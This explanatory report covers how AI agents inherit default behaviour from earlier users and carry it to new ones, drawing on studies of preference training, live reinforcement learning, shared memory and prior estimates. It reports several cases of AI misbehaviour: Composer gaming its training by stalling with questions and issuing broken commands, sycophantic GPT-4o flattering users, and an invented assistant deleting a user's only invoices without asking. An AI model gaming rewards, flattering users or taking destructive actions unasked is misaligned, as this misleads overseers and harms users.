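# How AI agents carry behaviour learned from one group of users to new users

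## What does it mean for an AI agent to start from defaults learned elsewhere?

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out actions on a user's behalf, such as editing files, booking travel or querying a database. Most current agents run on a large language model. An agent has to act before it knows much about the person using it, so developers usually start it with behaviour that worked for other users.

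Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on its sessions with experienced programmers. These programmers disliked interruptions, so the assistant learned to install packages, run commands and clear out old folders without asking, and to report afterwards. The company then offers the assistant to first-time users. A shop owner asks it to tidy a website, and it deletes a folder that held the only copy of last year's invoices. A programmer would probably have had a backup or stopped the command in time.

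The story is invented, but research on coding agents supports parts of it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that the freedom they grant an agent varies more between developers than between kinds of work. They also point out that a command can delete data and leave no trace in the finished code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%.

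*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which draws on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 developers, found that experienced programmers still plan the work and supervise it closely. Wu and colleagues cite usage records showing that experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often, but also interrupt more often. An agent that learned only from the approvals would take the same freedom with new users, without the supervision that made it safe.

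### Source users, target users and learned defaults

The experienced programmers in the story are the *source population*, the users or setting from which the agent learned its behaviour. The first-time users are the *target population*, the users or setting that the agent then serves. Acting without asking is a *learned default*, a behaviour the agent uses when it knows little about a user, because that behaviour worked for the source population.

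"Worked" can simply mean that the behaviour scored well on whatever the developer measured. Composer, the coding model in the programming tool Cursor, once developed the opposite habit to the assistant in the story. It put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, although the source users had not asked for more questions, because its training penalised it for bad code but not for code it never wrote. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the scoring.

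Beginners and experts work differently with the same agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a language model rated each user's grasp of the task. Expertise here means knowing the task, so an accountant who has never programmed but knows which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Novice sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of cases and everyone else in 5–7%. These figures don't establish that learned defaults cause the gap, since vague instructions could produce it too, but a developer who learns mainly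 from experts will see quite different sessions among beginners.

### What a learned default is not

A designer can also choose a default by hand. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans start in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of the user approving each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the date, the reasons and the way to switch back. Anthropic studied how earlier users handled approval prompts before it decided, so the line between chosen and learned defaults is a little blurred. But a person wrote this rule, and users can read it and change it. The same is true of a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation. Composer's habit of asking was never written as a rule, and Cursor discovered it only by monitoring the model.

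Preferences that an agent learns from its current user are a separate case. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, describe how chatbots store details from one person's conversations and draw on them later. *Hedwig* (2026) applies the idea to a coding agent, which adjusts how often it involves a developer based on that developer's responses so far. The rationale is that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for some time, so they cannot specify it on the first day. Until then, the agent needs another basis for deciding how often to involve them.

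An agent can combine what it learned from the user with what it learned from the population. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system that first learns which preferences tend to go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. The system then asks each new user five questions and predicts a profile covering fifteen criteria. Five entries rest on the user's own answers, and the other ten are inferred from those answers using the pattern learned from other people. The system matched simulated users' preferences 81% of the time, compared with 69% for an agent that had learned its questioning by trial and error, so using the pattern helped on average. A real user with an unusual combination of preferences could still answer all five questions truthfully and get a wrong profile.

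### Where a learned default sits

A learned default can sit in any of three places:

- *Model weights* are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and Cursor has updated Composer's from users' reactions as often as every five hours.
- A *shared memory* is a store of lessons that the agent writes after some users' sessions and reads in the sessions of others.
- A *statistical starting estimate* is a calculated guess about a new user's preferences, which the agent revises as that user makes choices.

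Where a default is stored affects how a developer can correct it. A developer can delete a bad entry from a shared memory, or widen a starting estimate so that new data changes it sooner, but a habit in the model's weights has no single entry to delete.

### Why developers start this way

An agent has no history with a new user. Bose and colleagues give the example of a physical therapist and a patient who both ask an assistant for the best way to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, while the patient wants simple advice in plain language. Neither says so unprompted, and an answer that suits one hinders the other.

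A developer can give a new user a *cold start*, using no information from that user or from earlier users, or a *warm start*, using estimates learned from earlier users. Researchers do not always make this distinction. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses "cold start" whenever a user has made no choices yet, even if the agent holds estimates from other people. The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing the disadvantages of each option for the new user.

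A system that starts with nothing learned elsewhere serves its first users badly. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, discuss a firm that recommends products successfully in the United States and wants to enter Europe. Starting from nothing there would waste the American data, much of which presumably still applies. It could also drive customers away in the first weeks, and customers who leave supply no more data to learn from. The argument applies to agents too, perhaps more strongly, because a shopper can ignore a poor recommendation, but an agent may already have acted on a poor choice by the time the user sees it.

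Experiments suggest that even a rough start helps. Arcanjo and colleagues asked a language model to guess how people make trade-offs, such as travel time against cost, and used its guesses as starting estimates. Across seven datasets, this improved predictions of a new user's choices by 5 to 40 percentage points compared with starting from no assumptions. Measured by the probability the predictions gave to people's actual choices, the guesses helped about as much as a survey of 6 to 40 earlier users. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) tested a system that learns reusable patterns from "source users" and applies them to "target users". With one past record from a target user, it reached 80.6% accuracy on one benchmark, slightly above a rival method's 79.3%.

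The kind of behaviour an agent carries over matters as much as the amount. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that a colleague may benefit from an employee's coding procedure but not from their naming convention. They built a shared memory that passes on procedures but keeps each user's preferences private. On simulated delivery, shopping and travel tasks, it raised average success by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points over agents that had only their own user's history. A version that also let agents see other users' preferences did worse on average with all four language models tested. Sharing helped most when an agent had little relevant experience of its own, as is usual with a new user.

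A warm start can also serve new users worse than a cold start would, which is called *negative transfer*. According to Arcanjo and colleagues, data from earlier users make a good starting point only if those users' preferences come from the same population as the new user's and they had done a comparable task. A developer entering a new market often cannot tell in advance whether either condition holds.

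### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the source and target populations or settings that changes how well the learned behaviour works. Its three kinds need different remedies.

Sometimes the new users differ from the people the agent learned from. The shop owner in the opening example belongs to a group that was rare or absent among the source users. This problem is well known in medicine, where *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* warns that the people whose data researchers use to estimate a diagnostic pattern may differ from the patients it is meant to help. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested the effect on language models. They grouped real chatbot users by how early they had joined and how much they wrote, then tuned small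 models on one group's requests. On another group's requests, these models lost about 87% of head-to-head comparisons with models tuned on that second group. The figure measures how often the models lost, not how much worse their answers were.

By the same study's main measure of similarity, requests from different user groups were slightly more alike than requests from different months. Yet models tuned on earlier months lost only 44% of comparisons on later ones. The study's design may partly explain this, because the competing models for later months had also trained on the earlier months, which made the models being compared more alike. Whatever the explanation, a developer cannot tell from the size of a shift alone how much it will harm a model's performance.

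In other cases the same kind of people want different things. Blanchet and colleagues imagine young, educated customers in the United States who keep their files in the cloud, while customers of the same age and education in an emerging market prefer flash drives. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an agent serves colleagues. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one user of a hospital database asks for a count of last year's patients, explaining that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores that meaning in shared memory. A later user asks the same question, means the calendar year, and gets 2 when the right answer is 0. Carry-over of this kind changed the outcome in 57–71% of the researchers' test runs. They designed the cases by hand to provoke the error, so the range is a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary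 use.

An agent's surroundings can also change while its users and their wishes stay the same. Suppose an assistant learned to delete files freely in a disposable practice environment and now works on somebody's only laptop. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar gap between real use and the simulated coding environments where developers usually train such models. They found the computer much easier to simulate than the human overseer. Hospitals face the same kind of change when they introduce a new laboratory test or replace paper records with electronic ones, and *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that those who document health data record such changes. The comparison with agents holds only partly, because a clinician usually reviews a clinical prediction before anyone acts on it.

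If the mix of people has changed, the developer may be able to fix the default by collecting more data from the groups that the source population lacked. If the new users want different things, more data from the source population will not help, because the old answers are wrong for them. Blanchet and colleagues consider this case harder because the causes are often cultural or political factors that the developer has never recorded. If the surroundings are new, the developer should test the agent where it will work.

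### What robustness, fairness and transparency ask

An agent is *robust* if it still behaves acceptably when the new users or the new setting differ from the old. In the strict version described by Blanchet and colleagues, the developer decides how large a shift to guard against, then picks the behaviour that does best in the worst case within that range. They compare the lost performance to an insurance premium, because a cautious policy does somewhat worse if nothing turns out to have changed. A cautious coding assistant would ask before each deletion, which would briefly interrupt experienced programmers, but the shop owner would still have the invoices.

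*Fairness* means that no group of new users gets markedly worse service because few people like them were in the source population. An average can hide such a failure. In one of Blanchet and colleagues' examples, the old market has so few educated women over fifty in rural areas that poor recommendations for them barely affect the overall result. The same error hurts the firm's overall result much more when it moves to a market where they are numerous, though these women were poorly served from the start. Treating everyone identically does not guarantee fairness either, because the therapist and the patient with back pain could receive the same answer, and it would fail one of them.

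*Transparency* requires that people can find out that the agent's starting behaviour came from others, what kind of users or setting it came from, and how to change it. Without this information, a user is unlikely to catch the error. The person who received the wrong patient count saw an ordinary number, with no sign that the agent had used a colleague's definition.

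## How does the behaviour of earlier users get into an agent?

Earlier users shape an agent in three main ways. Before release, people compare possible answers, and the developer trains the model to write the kind they chose. After release, the developer can keep training the model on users' reactions to it. An agent can also save lessons from one user in a shared memory and read them when serving another. Statistical starting estimates are simpler because a developer calculates them directly from earlier users' choices. The important choice is how much weight to give them.

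### Preference training

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it to be useful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. The model then writes its own answers, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

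In *preference training*, people's choices supply one of these signals:

1. Raters read a request with two or more candidate answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices as closely as possible.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

To fit the scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If u(a) and u(b) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers a to b is

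exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The formula has no term for who is choosing. If eight raters in ten always prefer answer a and the other two always prefer answer b, the pooled data look the same as if each of the ten had picked answer a 80% of the time.

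Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data *hidden context*. Who the rater was is one example. They proved that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of head-to-head comparisons it wins. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

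Suppose that 80% of the source population prefer answer A, then B, then C, and the other 20% prefer B, then C, then A. A wins 80% of its comparisons with B and 80% of those with C, so it scores 0.8. B wins 20% against A and all of them against C, an average of 0.6. C wins 20% against A and none against B, an average of 0.1. The model therefore learns to give answer A. Now suppose the agent moves to a target population in which the shares are reversed:

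| Answer | Score in the source population | Score in the target population |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Eighty percent of the new users rank answer A last, and a reward model fitted to their choices would have ranked B first. But moving the agent to them does not change it, so it keeps giving answer A until someone collects the new users' choices and retrains it.

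Borda count can also go against the majority of the source population. Suppose 60% of raters rank A first, B second and C last, and the other 40% rank B first, C second and A last. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.7, so B becomes the default because no one ranks it last. If the raters had never seen C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. The default therefore depends on which answers the developer offers as well as on who ranks them.

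Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. In the 60% case, A's supporters could pretend to prefer C to B. B's score would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would rank first with 0.6. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who know that their feedback trains the product might.

Another problem is that comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers mostly come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that mentioning the grant makes the answer one point less useful to each of the 80% of customers who are well off and fifty points more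 useful to each of the other 20%. Mentioning it is better by 9.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. The paper proves that no method can reliably recover such averages from comparisons alone. Ignoring the strength of preferences has some benefit, though, because a rule that followed the strongest ones could let a small group with extreme views set the default.

As a remedy, they propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, with a wide range where raters seem to disagree. They tested it on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. So the method detected the disagreement without labels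 showing which instruction each rater had followed.

This helps a developer find defaults that the source population disagreed about. It can't show which group wanted which default, or whether the defaults suit people who never rated anything.

### Who the raters are

The best-documented raters are those behind public research datasets. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare their own dataset, Community Alignment, with HH-RLHF and with PRISM, a 2024 dataset built to include more varied people:

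| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

Raters in the HH-RLHF dataset contributed almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, so a few people's habits could affect the result considerably. The dataset does not record who made each choice, so nobody can check whether one group outvoted another. PRISM and Community Alignment do record this.

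Community Alignment's raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling platform hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The researchers balanced a subset of 2,215 raters by age, gender and ethnicity. This source population is much broader than before, but it includes nobody from Africa or East Asia, and people who do paid labelling work may differ from their neighbours in other ways. The raters used for commercial models may also differ from these raters.

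*PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset covering several countries, describes PRISM as tilted strongly towards the West and too small to train a separate model add-on for each country. Such add-ons would avoid pooling people across countries, but would still pool people within each country. PLURAL has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has 53,988 for India and 32,648 for Brazil, even after PLURAL's filtering, which kept only conversations that raters started with their own prompt.

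More varied raters do not help if the answers they choose from are all alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. Three answers reflected different values, for instance a religious, a secular and a balanced reply, and the fourth was a language model's ordinary answer. Preferences varied widely within every country.

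The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and away from tradition and security. They matched only 41% of people's preferences. Another language model judged where each answer fell, and it agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, so the exact figure is uncertain. The answers leaned less this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional answers.

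Developers usually use existing models to write the answers that raters choose between. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from one model in the ordinary way, 60–80% of the sets contained no traditional answer or none that put security first. A grieving rater who wants an answer that mentions faith can't choose one if all four are secular, so the old model's defaults limit what the next model can learn about people.

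Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying to teach models each set of values from PRISM's requests. With the usual candidates, the retrained models expressed the intended values barely more often than the originals, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. When the candidates were instead four answers that a single model had been asked to write to reflect diverse values, the retrained models beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. A language model chose the preferred answers, so these experiments show what models could learn from the data, not what real raters would have taught them. Even so, a developer about to enter a new market should probably vary the candidate answers before paying for more raters.

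### Training on live use

Users react to work they need, unlike paid raters, who judge examples. A developer can turn users' reactions into rewards and retrain the model while people are using it. The company behind the programming tool Cursor first did this with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to show suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

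The chance that a suggestion will be accepted is an average over everyone using the product. Suppose experienced programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 35% of the time and beginners accept it 5% of the time. The average is 29% if 80% of users are experienced, which is high enough that the model learns to show the suggestion, but only 11% if 80% are beginners, which is too low. The model can avoid treating every user as average only if the code it is given shows what kind of user it is serving.

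Cursor's Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. In each round, the company releases a version of the model, records how users respond, and turns billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) from those sessions into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, then runs tests to catch anything that has got worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users. Each round takes about five hours. The speed matters because this kind of training works best when users are reacting to the current model rather than an older one.

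Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and because they are averages, they don't show whether beginners benefited as much as experienced programmers. Heavy users also produce more sessions, so they influence training more than people who open the tool once a week, unless the company corrects for that.

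Composer learned the habit of asking questions to put off risky edits, described earlier, through this loop. It also learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding any session in which the agent issued an invalid command, so those failures never counted against it. In both cases, users' reactions reached the model only after Cursor's own rules had filtered them.

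Jackson and colleagues note that a model in live training learns from "specific populations", which they see as an advantage because it could help them fit Composer to a particular company or type of work. This is also a risk for companies outside that population, because an agent that has learned one firm's coding habits would carry them to the next firm unless the developer kept the versions separate.

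SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November. Grok Build keeps Cursor's harness, the software that connects the model to files and commands (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the harness now also runs SpaceX's terminal tool. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) that the terminal tool can import settings and past sessions from Claude Code. It is unclear whether Composer's training loop is still running. If it is, people who switch from Claude Code will get defaults learned from Cursor's users, and their own reactions will start to change those defaults.

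### When user feedback changed everyone's default

In April 2025, users' ratings helped to change how ChatGPT answered everyone. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind the chatbot, on 24 and 25 April. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

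The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, among other changes. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that thumb ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so they were probably one cause among several.

OpenAI's tests on users did not catch the problem. The small group who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, and most of the company's other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. On the Sunday after the release, it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about another day.

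Unlike in the shop owner's case, the people who rated the answers and the people who received the new default were all ChatGPT users, so the main fault was in what the ratings measured. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and added that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". Users also choose whether to rate answers, so those who do may not resemble the rest.

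People do not always favour the more agreeable answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined 9,432 comparisons from Community Alignment's English conversations. Raters chose the more agreeable answer in 16.5% of them and the less agreeable one in 15.7%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. These raters were paid to compare several answers side by side, whereas a ChatGPT user usually presses a button under a single answer, often about their own life. This difference may explain part of the contrast, though no one has tested both kinds of feedback on the same people.

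Users can also be polite about a failure, or unaware of it. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) had very small language models work for a simulated user by day and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In the customer-service tasks, the simulated customer could not see whether the agent had made the right change in the database. When a separate model chose the training attempts by reading the customer's reactions, 80% of those it chose were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

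In the shopping tasks, where the user knew the outcome, an early version of that reader classified polite resignation as approval, and three of five models collapsed after training on its judgments. Across 97 two-week runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons ended up worse, with a correlation of −0.81. Each model served one simulated user, so the experiment does not test carry-over to new people. It does show that a user's thanks are weak evidence that a task succeeded. The first-time user in the opening example might well have thanked the assistant for a tidy website before noticing that the invoices were gone. A developer who pools thousands of thank-yous has the same problem.

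Even accurate feedback may apply only to the person who gave it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits each piece of feedback into parts before training on it. When a user points out a factual error, the correction goes into the model's default behaviour, because every good answer to that request should avoid the error. When a user asks for an analogy from the kitchen, the request goes to a separate component, which learns when such a refinement would suit the task. The system learns nothing from an unrelated request, such as one for a poem.

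The system does well on two benchmarks of learning from feedback, but it sorts feedback by comparing it with the task, regardless of who is asking. A rule that everyone in the original group of users takes for granted could therefore be mistaken for a correction and become the default for people who do not share it.

### Shared memory

A shared memory carries lessons between users without changing the model's weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much this helps. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released their data and test software.

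The test had 97 banking tasks. In each, a language model played a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent had to find the right rule among about 700 policy documents and make the correct changes in a database. The agent attempted every task four times, and it completed the first round of all 97 before starting the second. The researchers compared three conditions with the model Mistral Large:

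- With no memory, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts.
- With a verdict, it learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote its own lesson.
- With corrections, it also received the right sequence of actions after each failure.

Each lesson was a short rule for what to do in a particular situation. Over all attempts, the agent succeeded 6.4% of the time without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. With corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without memory. Corrections also raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

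The gains came from repeating the same tasks. When the agent reached the later tasks in the first round, its memory already held lessons from most of the earlier ones. Yet it solved only 5 tasks in that round with verdicts and 9 with corrections, compared with 6 for the agent without memory, and chance could explain these differences. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule. The result supports sharing lessons when a new user brings a problem the agent has met before, but it gives no reason to expect help with a new kind of problem.

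The feedback was also better than most companies could supply. Every verdict and correction was accurate and immediate, whereas real feedback can be late, missing or wrong. The researchers ran each condition only once.

Each model also received the memory that the other had built. Mistral Large's score rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude's lessons, higher than with its own. Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's. But both memories came from the same 97 tasks and the same simulated customers. The experiment changed which model read the lessons but kept the same users, so it can't show whether lessons from one group of users suit another.

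The quality of the lessons matters more when they are shared. Hu and colleagues built a system that shares procedures between users but keeps preferences private. They first built its memory from human demonstrations of web tasks. When they replaced these with records of an agent's own attempts, including its mistakes, the success rate fell by 5.9 percentage points with shared memory and by 1.5 points with private memory. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, because only the shared memory held lessons about the website being tested, and a bad lesson does most harm when it closely fits the task.

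### How one user's conventions reach another

Labelling each entry with its owner does not fully solve the problem. One version of Hu and colleagues' system also showed agents other users' preferences. It labelled each preference with its owner's name and instructed the agent not to put it above the current user's own. In about 3.4% of the tasks that failed while such preferences were in view, the agent had applied another user's preference and broken a requirement of the current user. For one model on coding tasks, the share was nearly 11%. A language model identified these cases, and the researchers counted only those it confirmed in all three checks.

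Records that look like general know-how can also contain users' personal preferences. Yang and colleagues, whose "last year" example appeared earlier, found that agents pick up other people's ways of handling data and doing tasks as well as their definitions. One user of a hospital database wants costs rounded to whole numbers, and a later user who needs exact figures gets rounded ones. In a workplace chat system, a user agrees that the agent should skip messages containing links when it measures how active people are. Someone else then asks for a ranking by total messages, and the agent leaves out the ones with links.

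The researchers tried having a language model clean each record before it entered the memory. The model rewrote the record to remove personal conventions, or discarded it if it could not separate them from the useful part. In the chat system, this cut the share of later tasks that went wrong from 57% to 6%. It helped much less in the two hospital databases, where the share fell from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. All these rates come from the hand-made cases described earlier.

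The hospital agent's memory held program code from earlier solutions as well as text. Cleaning removed the sentence that asked for rounding but left the command that did the rounding, which the agent then copied. A developer could search for a single command like that. Conventions about procedure were harder to remove because they affected the order of the steps and the structure of the whole program, so no single line contained them.

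## How strongly do learned defaults act on a new user, and when do they help or harm?

A learned default acts strongly on a new user when it takes a lot of that user's own behaviour to change it. This is clearest in statistical starting estimates, because the developer sets their strength as a number. Nobody can read such a number from a language model's weights, so the same arithmetic is only a rough guide to habits stored there.

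### How fast an inherited estimate gives way

Suppose the coding assistant in the opening example keeps an estimate of how often each user is happy for it to act without asking. The experienced programmers were happy with this 70% of the time, so the estimate for every new user starts at 70%. The shop owner's true rate is 20%, but the assistant acts without asking until its estimate falls below 50%.

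The developer can treat the inherited rate as a set of imaginary observations. The *prior strength*, k, is how many observations of the new user the inherited estimate is worth. If the inherited estimate is m, the agent starts as if it had already watched this user k times and k·m of those occasions had gone well. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, call such numbers pseudo-counts. Each real success or failure then adds one to the count. After n real observations with s successes, the estimate is (k·m + s) / (k + n). A user whose true rate is p produces n·p successes on average, so the expected estimate is

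(k·m + n·p) / (k + n).

This is a weighted average of the inherited rate and the user's own rate, with equal weights when the agent has observed the user k times.

With m = 0.7, p = 0.2 and k = 10, the expected estimate is 0.51 after six observations and 0.49 after seven, so the assistant needs seven observations to change its behaviour. With k = 40, it needs 27. The shop owner objects to four actions in five, so the assistant takes five or six unwelcome actions when k = 10 and about 22 when k = 40.

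For any threshold c between p and m, the estimate falls below c once n exceeds k(m − c) / (c − p). The delay is proportional to the prior strength k and grows as the user's true rate p approaches the threshold. A user with a true rate of 0.4 would need 21 observations with k = 10 and 81 with k = 40. A mild mismatch lasts longer than a severe one, although it leads to unwelcome actions less often.

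These figures are all averages. After seven observations with k = 10, about 58% of users like the shop owner would have an estimate below 0.5. The others happened to approve of two or more of the seven actions, so the assistant would keep acting without asking them.

It's tempting to set k to the number of earlier observations. If the developer had 10,000 records from programmers and simply added the shop owner's to them, the estimate would take 6,667 observations to fall below 0.5. A large source population shows precisely what its average member wants, but a new user may be far from average. In the standard version of this model, the best prior strength depends on how much users differ from each other:

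k = m(1 − m) / v − 1,

where v is the variance of the true rate across users. With m = 0.7, a strength of 10 suits a population whose rates have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and a strength of 40 suits one with about 0.07. Both figures assume that the new user comes from the same population as the old ones. If not, a strength that was right for the source population is too high for the target population.

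### When a warm start does harm

A weak prior isn't always safer, because a handful of observations is a noisy guide to what a user wants. The expected squared error of the estimate has two parts:

(k²(m − p)² + n·p(1 − p)) / (k + n)².

The part with (m − p)² comes from inheriting the wrong rate, and the other part comes from chance in the user's few observations. A common cold start gives every rate between 0 and 1 the same probability, which amounts to m = 0.5 and k = 2. After five observations, the typical error (the square root of the formula) compares as follows with a warm start at m = 0.7 and k = 10:

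| User's true rate | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The warm start helps the user who resembles the source population but more than doubles the error for the one who doesn't, a harm called negative transfer. If nine new users in ten have a rate of 0.6 and the tenth has a rate of 0.2, the typical error over all of them is 0.14 with the warm start and 0.16 with the cold start. The warm start therefore looks better overall even though it harms the tenth user. After 50 observations the difference between the two starts is much smaller, but the user with the rate of 0.2 still has an error of 0.10 with the warm start, compared with 0.06 with the cold start.

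An error in the estimate matters only if it changes what the agent does. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) shows this in a *bandit* problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only that action's result. In the simulations, the best action succeeds 60% of the time and the next best 50%. The agent starts with old data and allows for errors of up to five percentage points in the old success rates.

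If the old data underestimated the best action's rate but still put it above 45%, they helped. The old observations of the next-best action helped the agent rule it out, so the agent lost less by choosing that action than an agent without old data did. At 45% or below, the allowance was too small, and the agent started with the wrong action ranked first. For a developer, it therefore matters less whether inherited rates are exact than whether new users would rank the options in the same order.

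*ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a system that chooses which language model should answer each request. Its developers tested it with deliberately bad starting estimates, in one case swapping two models' scores so that the cheapest looked best. With a weak prior, the system's observations override the starting estimate within tens of requests. A weak prior therefore limits both the harm from a bad estimate and the benefit from a good one. The system learns about models, not users, but a developer setting k for new users faces the same choice.

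### How an agent gets locked in

So far, the agent has received some evidence about its mistake at every step, but it may receive none when it has more than one possible action. Suppose it can give a short answer (A) or a step-by-step explanation (B). It has inherited success rates of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B from earlier users. For the new user, the true rates are 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B.

An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate starts with A. As results come in, its estimate for A falls towards 0.5, but its estimate for B stays at 0.3 because it learns only about actions it takes. It therefore never tries B, and the user gets a good answer half the time instead of the nine times in ten that B would give. More experience doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate for A more precise.

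Extreme bad luck could make the agent switch away from A. With a prior strength of 10, fourteen failures in a row at the start would push A's estimate below 0.3. Fewer than one such user in a thousand would ever have results bad enough to cause a switch.

Inherited estimates make lock-in more likely, but it can happen without them. Russo and colleagues simulated an agent that starts with no information and chooses among actions with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the agent tries the worst action first and succeeds, its estimate for that action rises above the 0.5 it still assigns to the others. The estimate then settles near 0.7, so the agent has no reason to switch.

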